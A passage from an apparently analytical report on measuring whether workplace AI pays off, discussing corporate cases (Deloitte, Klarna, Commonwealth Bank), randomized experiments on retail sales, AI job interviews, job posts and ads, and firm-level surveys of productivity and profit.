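The damage to working relationships may be harder to put a price on. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of those surveyed saw colleagues who had sent them workslop as less creative, capable or reliable. If recipients start checking everything these colleagues send, r rises even for the good work.

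### Failures that appear after the savings

Failures are the hardest part of the formula to estimate, because they appear after the company has counted a task as finished. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave an Australian government department a report on the welfare compliance system, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

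Looking up every reference would have cost far less than the contract was worth. The refund is only part of L, since the firm also had to correct the report and answer for it publicly. The case shows how large a loss can be, but we can't estimate f from it because nobody outside Deloitte knows how many of its AI-assisted reports had no such errors.

The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

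Klarna kept the assistant, although many people took this as proof that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The new hires and the larger savings are compatible if people handle the cases where a bad answer is expensive. Still, the number of agents replaced measures only labour the company no longer pays for, and it would not fall if a customer left after a bad chat.

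Commonwealth Bank of Australia was quicker to reverse its job cuts. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that it had not assessed the jobs adequately, and let the affected staff stay.

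Even the bank's own figure, a reduction of 2,000 calls a week, seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. That is about nine calls per person per working day, which would not have freed that many full-time employees unless the calls were very long or the bot also took over other work.

The bank's reversal shows the value of waiting before treating a forecast as a saving. Suppose keeping an employee for three more months costs $15,000, and replacing an employee the company still needs costs $30,000. If three months is long enough to find out whether the company needs that person, waiting is cheaper when the chance that it does is more than 50%. The reversal doesn't show that the voice bot was useless, and 61% of the successful projects in *The Enterprise AI Playbook* followed an earlier failure.

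## Experiments that follow AI-assisted work to sales, hires and growth

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank announced savings from AI before they knew how it had affected their service. A company can learn more by giving the tool to some people at random and measuring what happens after the task is finished. Few published experiments measure these later results, and those that do come mostly from online retail, recruitment, advertising and small business.

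The result a company wants is often a count multiplied by a rate. For a recruiter, for example,

lasting hires = job offers × share of offers that lead to a lasting hire.

A proxy usually measures only the number of units. It overstates the effect of AI if the additional units are worth less than the earlier ones, and understates it if AI also makes each unit better. It can miss the effect entirely when AI does something the company wasn't doing before.

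### Answers that customers did not get before

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* reports seven randomized experiments run at a large international online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. The table covers the five for which the researchers had detailed data. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| AI feature | What the comparison group got | Change in share who bought | Change in sales |
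|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Notice that no help was available | +21.7% | +16.3% |
| Interpretation of search terms | Literal translation | +1.2% | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Messages to customers' phones | Messages written by staff | +3.0% | +1.6%* |
| Titles of Google ads | Sellers' own titles | −2.3%* | −4.5%* |

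(For Google ads, the figures are the share of products that sold and the sales per product.)

The retailer's human agents served only customers who had already bought something, so nobody answered these questions before the chatbot arrived. The chatbot therefore saved no working time, and its value would have been zero in a report of hours saved.

The 16.3% figure is also a poor forecast for a shop that already answers such questions, because it comes from a comparison with an unhelpful notice. In other tests, the chatbot alone did about as well as human agents. Customers whose chatbot could pass them to a person spent 11.5% more than customers served only by people, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

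AI-written product descriptions also helped most for products that had little description before. Among English-language products, sales rose by 6.5% where the original description had fewer than 50 words, but the researchers found no significant increase where it was longer. A manager who only counted new descriptions would have missed this difference.

In the phone message experiment, the number of different messages grew far more than sales did. Staff had written about 2,000, and AI produced nearly 2.7 million. Clicks rose by 3.1% and sales by 1.6%, though the rise in sales could be chance. Only about 40% of the customers assigned to the AI group received AI messages, so the effect on sales among those who did may be nearer 4%, which is still small compared with a thousandfold increase in messages.

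The Google ads with AI-written titles got fewer views and clicks than those with the sellers' titles. The researchers suspect that the model, which had not been adapted to advertising, left out words that shoppers search for.

Sales can also be a misleading measure if AI persuades people to make purchases they regret. The researchers tracked returns for a year, and return rates fell by 3.9% in the description experiment and by 11.4% in the message experiment. Customers who bought spent about as much as before, so the additional sales came from more people buying.

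The researchers calculate that the four features with positive estimates together add about $5 in sales per consumer per year. More than half of this comes from search, and that part is uncertain. The search experiment covered customers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, languages the retailer had served badly, so customers who search in English or Spanish may gain less. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on search sales is also wide, from just above zero to almost 6%. The researchers also assume that a typical consumer questions the chatbot every two months, which seems generous. The $5 is revenue, before the retailer pays for the goods and the AI.

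One of the five researchers worked for the retailer and two consulted for it. The team did publish the failed ad titles but left them out of the total.

### Slower hiring that filled more jobs

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview by a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

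| Measure | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median days from first interview contact to offer decision | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Median days from application to first day at work | 19 | 22 |
| Applicants who received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants who started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The times in the first two rows cover only people who applied remotely and started the job. The AI agent reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to start reviewing interviews they had not conducted themselves. AI interviews led to 17% more hires who were still employed a month after starting, but a company that judged the agent by time to hire would have concluded that it made recruitment slightly worse.

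Most of that 17% gain comes from the 12% rise in offers. The rest comes from a 5% rise in lasting hires per offer, because a larger share of people with offers started work. Among those who started, 82% stayed for a month in both groups, so the gain is not evidence that people hired after an AI interview stay longer.

The newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, even though recruiters made more offers. A likely reason is that the AI interviews gave recruiters more information. Half of them covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews, and human recruiters more often ended an interview early. They may have been turning away suitable people whom they had barely questioned. The transcripts fit this explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because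 it didn't vary how thorough the interviews were.

Asked to forecast the results, 48% of the company's recruiters expected lower retention with AI interviews, and only 13% expected higher retention. In the AI interviews that were analyzed, 5% of applicants refused to talk to a machine, and technical failures ended 7% of the interviews. The 17% figure already accounts for these losses because the comparison includes everyone assigned to an AI interview.

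Cost per interview is another misleading proxy. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage market, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier. At $3.03, AI never pays for itself in their calculation, which leaves out the additional hires. If every applicant has one interview, 1,000 AI interviews at that price cost $550 more than human ones and produce eight more lasting hires, or about $69 per additional hire. The jobs pay at least $280 a month in an industry that is always short of staff, so $69 looks like a good price even if reviewing the interviews adds to it.

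*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports an 18% gain in lasting hires but warns that the evidence comes from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. A month is also a short time in which to judge whether a hire lasts. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

The experiment also couldn't measure whether AI interviews deter people from applying, because everyone in it had already applied. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower among those who learned that AI would match them with employers. If a reputation for AI interviews cut applications by a quarter, and the people who stayed away were like those who applied, the 17% gain in lasting hires would become a 12% loss. The real loss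 of applicants may be much smaller, because the settings differ and 78% of the applicants in the Philippines who made a choice picked the AI interviewer. A company can find out only by tracking how many people apply as well as what happens to those who do.

### When a document no longer shows effort

In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), a recruitment platform invited 4,323 applicants for real jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. People who spend 30 to 40 minutes on an interview probably want the job more than those who don't, so recruiters also learn something from who completes one. AI writing tools can make motivation harder to judge by removing effort that used to show how serious someone was.

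*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work. The marketplace offered a random group of employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they made no more hires than employers who weren't offered a draft.

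*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives slightly different figures that show how the gain was lost. Employers offered a draft were 20% more likely to post a job, and each post drew 5% more applications but was 18% less likely to lead to a hire. The table applies these percentages to an invented group of 1,000 employers, half of whom would have posted a job without AI.

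| | Without AI drafts | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts | 500 | 600 |
| Applications (20 or 21 per post) | 10,000 | 12,600 |
| Hires | 200 | 197 |
| Applications per hire | 50 | 64 |

If the additional 100 posts never led to a hire and the other 500 led to hires at the same rate as before, the share of posts with a hire would fall by 17%, which is nearly all of the observed drop. This fits the 2025 version's finding that the additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. Before AI, the effort of writing a post had kept many of them from posting.

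Jobseekers can't tell which posts are serious, so they waste applications on ones that aren't. AI-drafted posts were also more generic, which made it harder to judge whether a job was suitable. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved in time. That loss isn't included in the employer's writing time or the marketplace's count of posts.

The experiment used a model from early 2024 or earlier. A newer model could write more specific posts, but it would make posting at least as easy for employers who don't intend to hire. A small fee for each post might again deter those employers, at little cost to employers who do intend to hire.

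Employers face the same problem with job applications. A proposal tailored to one job used to be evidence that the freelancer had read the post and wanted the work. Galdin and Silbert (2025) measure how closely freelancers' proposals match the jobs they apply for, to study how language models weaken that evidence. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen by 45% in a year. A jobseeker who sends twice as many applications is more productive if we count applications sent, but employers now learn less from each one.

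However, help with writing doesn't always destroy information. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, jobseekers who got help with their résumés were hired 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and the researchers found no sign that employers were less satisfied with them. The tool was an older one without generative AI. It reduced errors and made the résumés easier to read, which probably helped employers see abilities that clumsy writing had hidden.

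The difference seems to be whether the tool makes existing information clearer or produces more documents with less information in each. Even the 8% might shrink if everyone used the tool, because most openings go to one person and some of the jobseekers with better résumés may have been hired in place of others.

### More advertisements, similar clicks

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 2,234 people recruited online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned each person to work with either another participant or an AI agent that could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images. Everyone had 40 minutes. The experiment ran in October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, both now well behind the best models.

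People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per worker, so each ad took a third less human working time. Teams of two people still produced more ads per team, about 7.7 against 5.8, because they had twice as many workers. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it did not measure how much AI adds to one person's output. Some of the 50% difference may reflect the time two strangers spent agreeing with each other.

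Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. They rated themselves equally likely to click on either kind of ad.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two groups did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The ads averaged fewer than four clicks each, so the estimate is fairly rough, and the click rate for human-AI ads could plausibly be anywhere from 6% lower to 4% higher.

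The number of ads produced is a useful measure if the think tank wants cheaper ads, because each ad took less labour and worked about as well. But it is a poor guide to how many more readers the think tank will gain. A campaign with a fixed budget shows ads to about the same number of people however many versions it has, so 50% more ads would not bring 50% more visitors.

Having more versions helps an advertiser who tests many and keeps the best, but only if they differ, and the text of the human-AI ads was more alike. A tool can slightly improve the average ad and still make an outstanding one less likely.

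Ju and Aral argue that the overall result hides a real benefit. Ads with better-rated text got more clicks, and they estimate that the better text in human-AI ads raised the click rate by about 1%. But the experiment didn't randomize text quality, so ads with good text may have had other strengths. The think tank also pays for whole ads, so it doesn't benefit from a gain that disappears once the images are included. The separate ratings of text and images are more useful for dividing the work. With these models, the ratings suggest giving the text to AI and leaving the choice of image to people.

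### Gains and losses behind an average

The retailer's average sales gains came mostly from customers who had bought little in the month before the experiments. The effects were smaller and not statistically significant for customers with more past purchases. An established shop whose customers know what they want might therefore gain less from the same software than a new one.

In the Philippines, the gains from offering a choice of interviewer were also uneven. Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had lower test scores than those who chose a human (in language, for example, 3.1 versus 3.4 out of 6). Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study with the same company, which found that offering a choice, rather than assigning the interviewer, helps the firm and highly skilled applicants but leaves less experienced applicants worse off. The firm's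 hiring figures would show its own benefit but not the harm to those applicants.

A tool can also have large effects that average out to nearly zero. Otis and co-authors gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. The assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost, according to the summary by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026).

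Most experiments on single tasks find the reverse, including the one by Cruces and colleagues. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an invented business problem and asked them to answer an email from their boss about it. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14 because the less educated group gained more.

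The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the one in Argentina grouped people by education and the one in Kenya grouped them by past business results. Differences in the work may also matter. In Argentina, everyone received the same problem and all the information needed to solve it, while an entrepreneur has to decide which problem to ask about, recognize which suggestions suit the business, and bear the losses from bad ones. AI can write a good answer for someone who would have written a poor one, but that person may also be less able to tell when the answer is wrong.

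Some evidence on this comes from the Argentine experiment, in which participants afterwards answered questions without AI. People who had relied heavily on the assistant wrote good emails even if they put in little effort. They did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the problem. A manager who saw only the emails could not have told which employees understood the business problem.

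An average effect can mislead a company deciding who should have a tool. Suppose a company gives an AI adviser to 100 branch managers, and half of the branches gain $1,000 a month while the other half lose $1,000. The average effect is zero, so the company might cancel the adviser. If it can identify the losing branches beforehand, say from last year's profits, it can keep the adviser in the other 50 and gain $50,000 a month. It would have to choose the groups before looking at the results, because if it tries enough ways to divide 100 branches, some group will seem to have gained by chance.

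## Whether the gains appear in revenue, productivity and profit

Experiments can show how one tool affected one company's sales or hires, but it is harder to tell whether AI in general has made companies more productive or profitable, because researchers can't randomly assign it to whole companies. Instead, they survey executives or compare the records of firms and workers that use AI with those of firms and workers that don't. Most of these studies have found small effects or none, but some could not have detected gains as small as the ones executives report.

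### What executives say

In the survey that NBER's digest summarizes, nearly 6,000 executives were also asked how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89% saw no effect on sales per employee and more than 90% saw none on employment. The abstract of the paper's first version, from February, put the share of firms reporting no effect at over 80%, while the March revision puts it at nine in ten, which can also be true but gives a rather different impression.

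NBER puts AI's average effect on productivity so far at 0.29%. About 31% of the firms don't use AI. If they are counted among the 89% that saw no effect, roughly one in six of the firms that use AI saw some effect.

The same executives expect more from the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a larger productivity gain (2.3%) than American employees do (0.9%). They also expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2%, whereas employees expect AI to increase it by 0.5%.

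Executives who see no effect may be wrong because, like their employees, they can't observe what would have happened without AI. If AI adds 1% to sales per employee in a year when prices and demand add 4%, probably nobody in the company will notice the 1%. The survey is good evidence that large effects were rare up to the end of 2025, but it can't rule out small ones.

### Perceived and implied gains

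Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured the productivity gain in two ways. Around the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 executives at US firms, mostly chief financial officers. The perceived gain is the executive's direct estimate of how much AI raised output per worker. To get the implied gain, the researchers took the executive's estimates of AI's effects on revenue and on employment and calculated

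implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 2% and let it manage with 1% fewer people, the implied gain is 3%. The averages below come from "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce" and its Internet Appendix (2026).

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |

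The averages don't show that the implied gain in 2025 was zero or less at three-quarters of the firms. The paper describes the implied gains for 2026, 1.6% for small firms and 2.4% for large ones, as medians, but they must be averages, because the appendix gives a median of zero for all firms together.

Baslandze and colleagues think perceived gains are larger than implied gains mainly because revenue takes time to respond. They note that the perceived gain for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in each of four broad sectors, which is consistent with revenue lagging by a year. The match is less convincing because the 2026 figure is a forecast, and executives who overestimate AI's effect on productivity may also overestimate future revenue.

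Part of the difference could come from rounding. Executives chose from bands, and the researchers counted "little to no change" as zero and "1 to 5%" as 3%. Suppose AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.8% and cut its employment by 0.4%, raising revenue per employee by 1.2%. The executive could correctly choose "1 to 5%" for output per worker and "little to no change" for both revenue and employment. The perceived gain would be 3% and the implied gain zero. The researchers found similar results with other ways of converting the bands into numbers, but no conversion can recover the small changes that executives reported as "little to no change".

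Implied gains were larger at firms that wanted AI to develop products or to reach or serve customers. Among firms that invested in AI, those that rated product development as a very important reason had implied gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than those that didn't, and the difference was the same for reaching or serving customers. For cutting labour costs, the difference was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the finding in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* that the largest sales gain in the online retailer's experiments came where AI answered questions that nobody had answered before.

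However, the implied gain counts only revenue and employees, which puts cost cutting at a disadvantage. A firm that uses AI to replace a $200,000 advertising agency contract raises its profit, but its implied productivity gain is zero. The survey therefore shows which aims go with higher revenue per employee, but it is weaker evidence of which aims raise profit most.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

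Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used official records instead of executives' estimates. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, marketing and customer support. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, and used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

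Two years after the release, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The researchers also found no effect among daily chatbot users, among people who reported large productivity gains, or at workplaces that encouraged and paid for chatbots and trained staff to use them.

Chatbots did change people's work. At workplaces that promoted them, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had more to do. This was true of one in ten teachers who had never used one, mostly because their students were using AI.

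Productivity could have risen despite these results. If a marketing team produces 5% more work for the same pay and hours, the employer keeps the gain and the Danish records show no change. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for this because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. Even if employees had received the full 1.4% productivity gain that executives expect from AI as higher pay, the effect would have been too small for the study to rule out.

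### Company accounts

The most favourable estimate comes from Aldasoro and co-authors, who linked a European Investment Bank survey to company accounts for 2019 to 2024. According to the review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), they found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with the gains concentrated in large firms.

The European figure of 4% and the 0.6% implied by the American survey measure different things. The 4% applies to firms that adopted AI and may have built up over several years, while the 0.6% is an average over all firms for a single year. The European gains also came through capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment, software or other capital to work with. In the American survey, capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the implied gains expected for 2026, because most firms mainly buy subscriptions and services.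 The 4% may therefore be a poor guide to what a company would gain from buying chatbot licences and changing nothing else. The European data also start in 2019, so much of the AI they cover must be older than ChatGPT.

Successful firms adopt AI sooner, so comparisons between AI users and other firms must account for this. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence that AI users are more productive largely because they were productive before they adopted it. The exception was firms that developed their own AI.

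*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses a more recent survey of about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. On average, AI users were no more likely than non-users to have become more productive in recent months, though information technology and research were exceptions. But the measure is crude. It classes a firm as more productive if revenue rose while employment did not, or if revenue held steady while employment fell. Firms where both rose, such as a company that launched a successful AI product and hired people to sell it, are left out because the answers don't show which rose faster.

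*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score large listed US companies from 1 to 5 on their use of AI, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% received the top score. Companies with high scores had higher profit margins than companies that didn't use AI, but no higher revenue per employee.

The researchers say they are describing a relationship, not a cause. The scoring is another reason for caution, because the top score requires AI to be "a core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". A company that profits from AI is more likely to describe it that way, so the score partly depends on the result it is supposed to explain. In addition, two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 were technology firms, some of which sell AI.

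*The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports the opposite effect among American banks. It studies 809 financial institutions and estimates that adopting generative AI lowered return on equity, the profit per dollar of shareholders' money, by 4.28 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the cost of chips, data scientists, cloud services and consultants. But for a bank that earns 12% on its equity, that drop would mean losing more than a third of its profit. The average adopter is unlikely to have spent that much on generative AI, so something else probably lowered these banks' profits at about the same time.

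### Profit, and the claim that 95% of projects fail

Higher revenue per employee doesn't always mean higher profit. Suppose a firm has revenue of $400,000 per employee, roughly what the medians in the American survey imply, and AI adds 0.6%, or $2,400. If delivering the extra goods or services costs $2,000, $400 is left to pay for the AI. Small firms in the survey expected to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026. Spending that much would leave a profit of $43 per employee.

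Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June 2026, and 37% said AI had contributed to operating profit. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also called its value "significant". Both shares were about the same as in 2025, although the share of AI-using organizations scaling the technology across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%.

The 37% is a share of respondents, not of audited companies. More than a quarter of the respondents who used AI in their jobs were middle managers or more junior staff, who may not know what affects their company's profit. The question also counts any contribution, however small. But respondents who saw no effect on total profit did report financial gains in individual departments, which may be too small to notice in the company's overall result.

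*The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, became famous in 2025 for its far gloomier claim that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

The 95% corresponds to the report's figures on AI systems built for particular tasks. About 60% of organizations had evaluated such a system, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. By these figures, one in four pilots succeeded, and the 95% includes the roughly 40% of organizations that had never evaluated such a system. The count excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organizations had deployed.

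If the percentages describe the 52 organizations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them. Three successes in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%, and this sample was not random. The researchers described the figures as only directionally accurate. They also had no accounts from which to calculate returns, so a project reported as having no measurable effect on profit might still have had one. The report is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled to get custom AI tools into use by mid-2025, but it doesn't show what share of AI projects lose money.

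### Delay and uncounted investment

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers an explanation. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to train people, reorganize work and develop new processes. Most of this investment never appears in the accounts as an asset, as a machine would. Productivity therefore looks too low while firms are making the investment and too high later, when the investment starts to produce returns.

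A hypothetical company has 100 employees and annual revenue of $20 million. For two years, everyone spends 5% of their time learning to use AI and redesigning their work, and revenue falls by 5%. In this example, the new skills and processes are worth what they cost.

| Year | Revenue | Uncounted investment | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
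| Before AI | $20.0m | – | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $19.0m | $1.0m | $190,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $19.0m | $1.0m | $190,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 onwards | $20.6m | – | $206,000 | $206,000 |

A manager who judges the project after two years sees productivity 5% lower than before AI. One who compares year 3 with year 2 sees a gain of 8.4%, although productivity is only 3% higher than before AI. The $2 million investment brings in $0.6 million a year, so recovering it takes more than three years of higher revenue.

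However, the first two years would look the same if the training were useless, and only the later rise shows that it was an investment. *The Innovation Tax* interprets the fall in banks' profits as an investment phase, but a fall alone can't establish that. Yu and colleagues also describe a J-curve, in which profit margins first fall and then rise. Their curve shows how margins differ across companies, from those that don't use AI to those that use it heavily, rather than how margins change from year to year.

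McElheran and co-authors provide better evidence, having followed American establishments that used AI in industrial processes, with data from 2017 and 2021. According to *From the firm- to the application-level*, older establishments had losses in the short run and gains later. This shows that gains can follow early losses, but industrial AI from before ChatGPT may need much more reorganization than a chatbot does.

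The Danish survey helps separate the temporary work that AI creates from the permanent work. Fitting AI into the workplace is an investment that should take less time once the tools are established. Checking AI output is more likely to keep taking time unless the output becomes more reliable. Checking and compliance made up a larger share of the new tasks than integration did, so it would be too optimistic to treat all the additional work as investment.

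### Shallow use

A simpler possibility is that most companies don't use AI enough to affect their results. About 70% of the euro-area firms use it, but only 7% call their use significant. In the American survey, half of all firms planned to spend $35,000 or less on AI in 2026. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in those hours, they would get only 4.5% more done in a 40-hour week, before any losses to bottlenecks, rework or tasks of little value.

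If shallow use is the reason, companies that use AI more should gain more. The evidence is mixed. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported large profits from AI said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But there were only 92 such respondents, and McKinsey identified them by their results. A profitable company may also find it easier to pay for a redesign.

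The Danish study, however, found no effect on pay or hours, even for daily users at workplaces that had invested in chatbots. Among the information technology and research firms in the euro area, those that used AI occasionally were about as likely as heavy users to report higher productivity. Neither result is conclusive for current tools. Even daily chatbot use in 2024 was limited compared with handing whole tasks to agents, as some companies do now.

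Suppliers' records could show more precisely who uses AI and for what. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) analyzes such records for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, and warns against equating rapid adoption with an immediate change in productivity. It recommends that future studies link these records to firms' output, which would be a much better test than asking executives whether their use of AI is significant.

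### Gains that go to customers

AI can also create value that the company doesn't keep. Suppose translating a document costs translation firms $80 and they charge $100. If AI cuts the cost to $60, the first firm to adopt it doubles its profit per document from $20 to $40. But once most firms have AI, competition pushes the price down to $80, and the profit returns to $20.

| Per document | Before AI | One firm has AI | Most firms have AI |
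|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Profit of a firm with AI | – | $40 | $20 |
| Profit of a firm without AI | $20 | $20 | $0 |

AI is worth $20 per document to a firm that would now make no profit without it. But the firm may conclude that AI was worthless if it compares its profit before and after AI, because customers have received the whole $20 saving and profit is $20 per document both times. If labour is the only cost, employees translate 33% more documents per hour, but revenue per hour rises by less than 7% because each document sells for less. A study that measures productivity by revenue would miss most of the improvement.

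Competition can therefore explain why profits stay flat over time. It doesn't explain well why some studies find no difference between users and non-users in the same market, because the firms with AI do clearly better in the last column of the table.

There is also little sign that prices have fallen. Ferrando and colleagues found that firms that made significant use of AI expected their prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did. They may be selling better products or passing on the cost of AI. These are only expectations, and the survey does not follow prices across a whole market, where the effect of competition would appear.

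Employees could receive the gains instead, as higher pay or an easier workday. The Danish records rule out a large average effect on pay. Of the chatbot users there, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they spent it on breaks or leisure, though people may not like to admit to that in a survey.

### Effects too small to detect

Productivity varies so much between firms that a small effect of AI is hard to detect. Suppose annual growth in revenue per employee has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across firms, for reasons unrelated to AI. The rule of thumb from the first section, 16σ²/δ², then gives the number of firms a study needs.

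| True effect of AI on annual growth | AI users needed | Non-users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.8 points | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 4 points | 225 | 225 |

The euro-area survey had about 1,800 non-users, too few to detect a gain of 0.6 points even if it had collected exact figures. It recorded only whether revenue and employment had risen or fallen. Its finding of no average difference is therefore compatible with the gain implied by the American survey.

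Unlike the others, this explanation concerns the studies rather than the firms. But if AI had already raised the typical user's productivity by 10% or 20%, as some reports of time savings suggest, studies of this size should have found the increase.

### Executives who expect too much

Perceived gains may exceed implied ones because the perceptions are wrong. Software developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and executives are further from the work than those developers were. McKinsey's respondents also have a poor record of predicting AI's effects. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys.

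Finance executives are much better at forecasting ordinary business results than at estimating AI's effects. Baslandze and colleagues compared executives' predictions of revenue, prices, wages and costs with what happened at the same firms from 2022 to 2025, and the industry averages matched closely. Executives have years of experience with revenue and wages but very little with AI. They can also see total revenue in the accounts, but they have no figure for the share AI produced.

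Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, attributes the lack of productivity gains to the way companies introduce AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma describes an analysis of company finances and millions of Glassdoor employee reviews. It found that productivity was strongly linked to employees' feelings about AI but had no measurable link to management's optimism about it. Ma argues that AI-related layoffs make employees hostile to the technology, which cancels its benefits. This could be true, but low productivity may instead cause the hostility, since employees at a struggling company may dislike AI because they expect to lose their jobs.

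Investors seem doubtful about such layoffs too. Ma and his colleagues found that share prices barely moved on average when companies announced AI-related job cuts. Companies that expected the cuts to raise profits presumably hoped their share prices would rise, although prices may already have reflected cuts that investors expected.

New data could soon show whether delay or optimism better explains the gap between perceived and implied gains. If the finance executives are right about the lag, the next survey should show an implied gain for 2026 close to the 1.8% they forecast. If the implied gain stays near 0.6% while perceived gains keep rising, optimism becomes the better explanation. The Danish researchers could provide a stronger test once they have company accounts for 2023 and later, because they already know which workplaces encouraged chatbot use.

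## How to measure quality and later results inside an organization

A company can find out whether an AI tool is worth its cost by comparing employees who have the tool with employees who don't. Suppose a company with 240 support agents is considering an assistant that drafts replies, and 20% of its customers currently come back with the same problem.

### Deciding what would count as success

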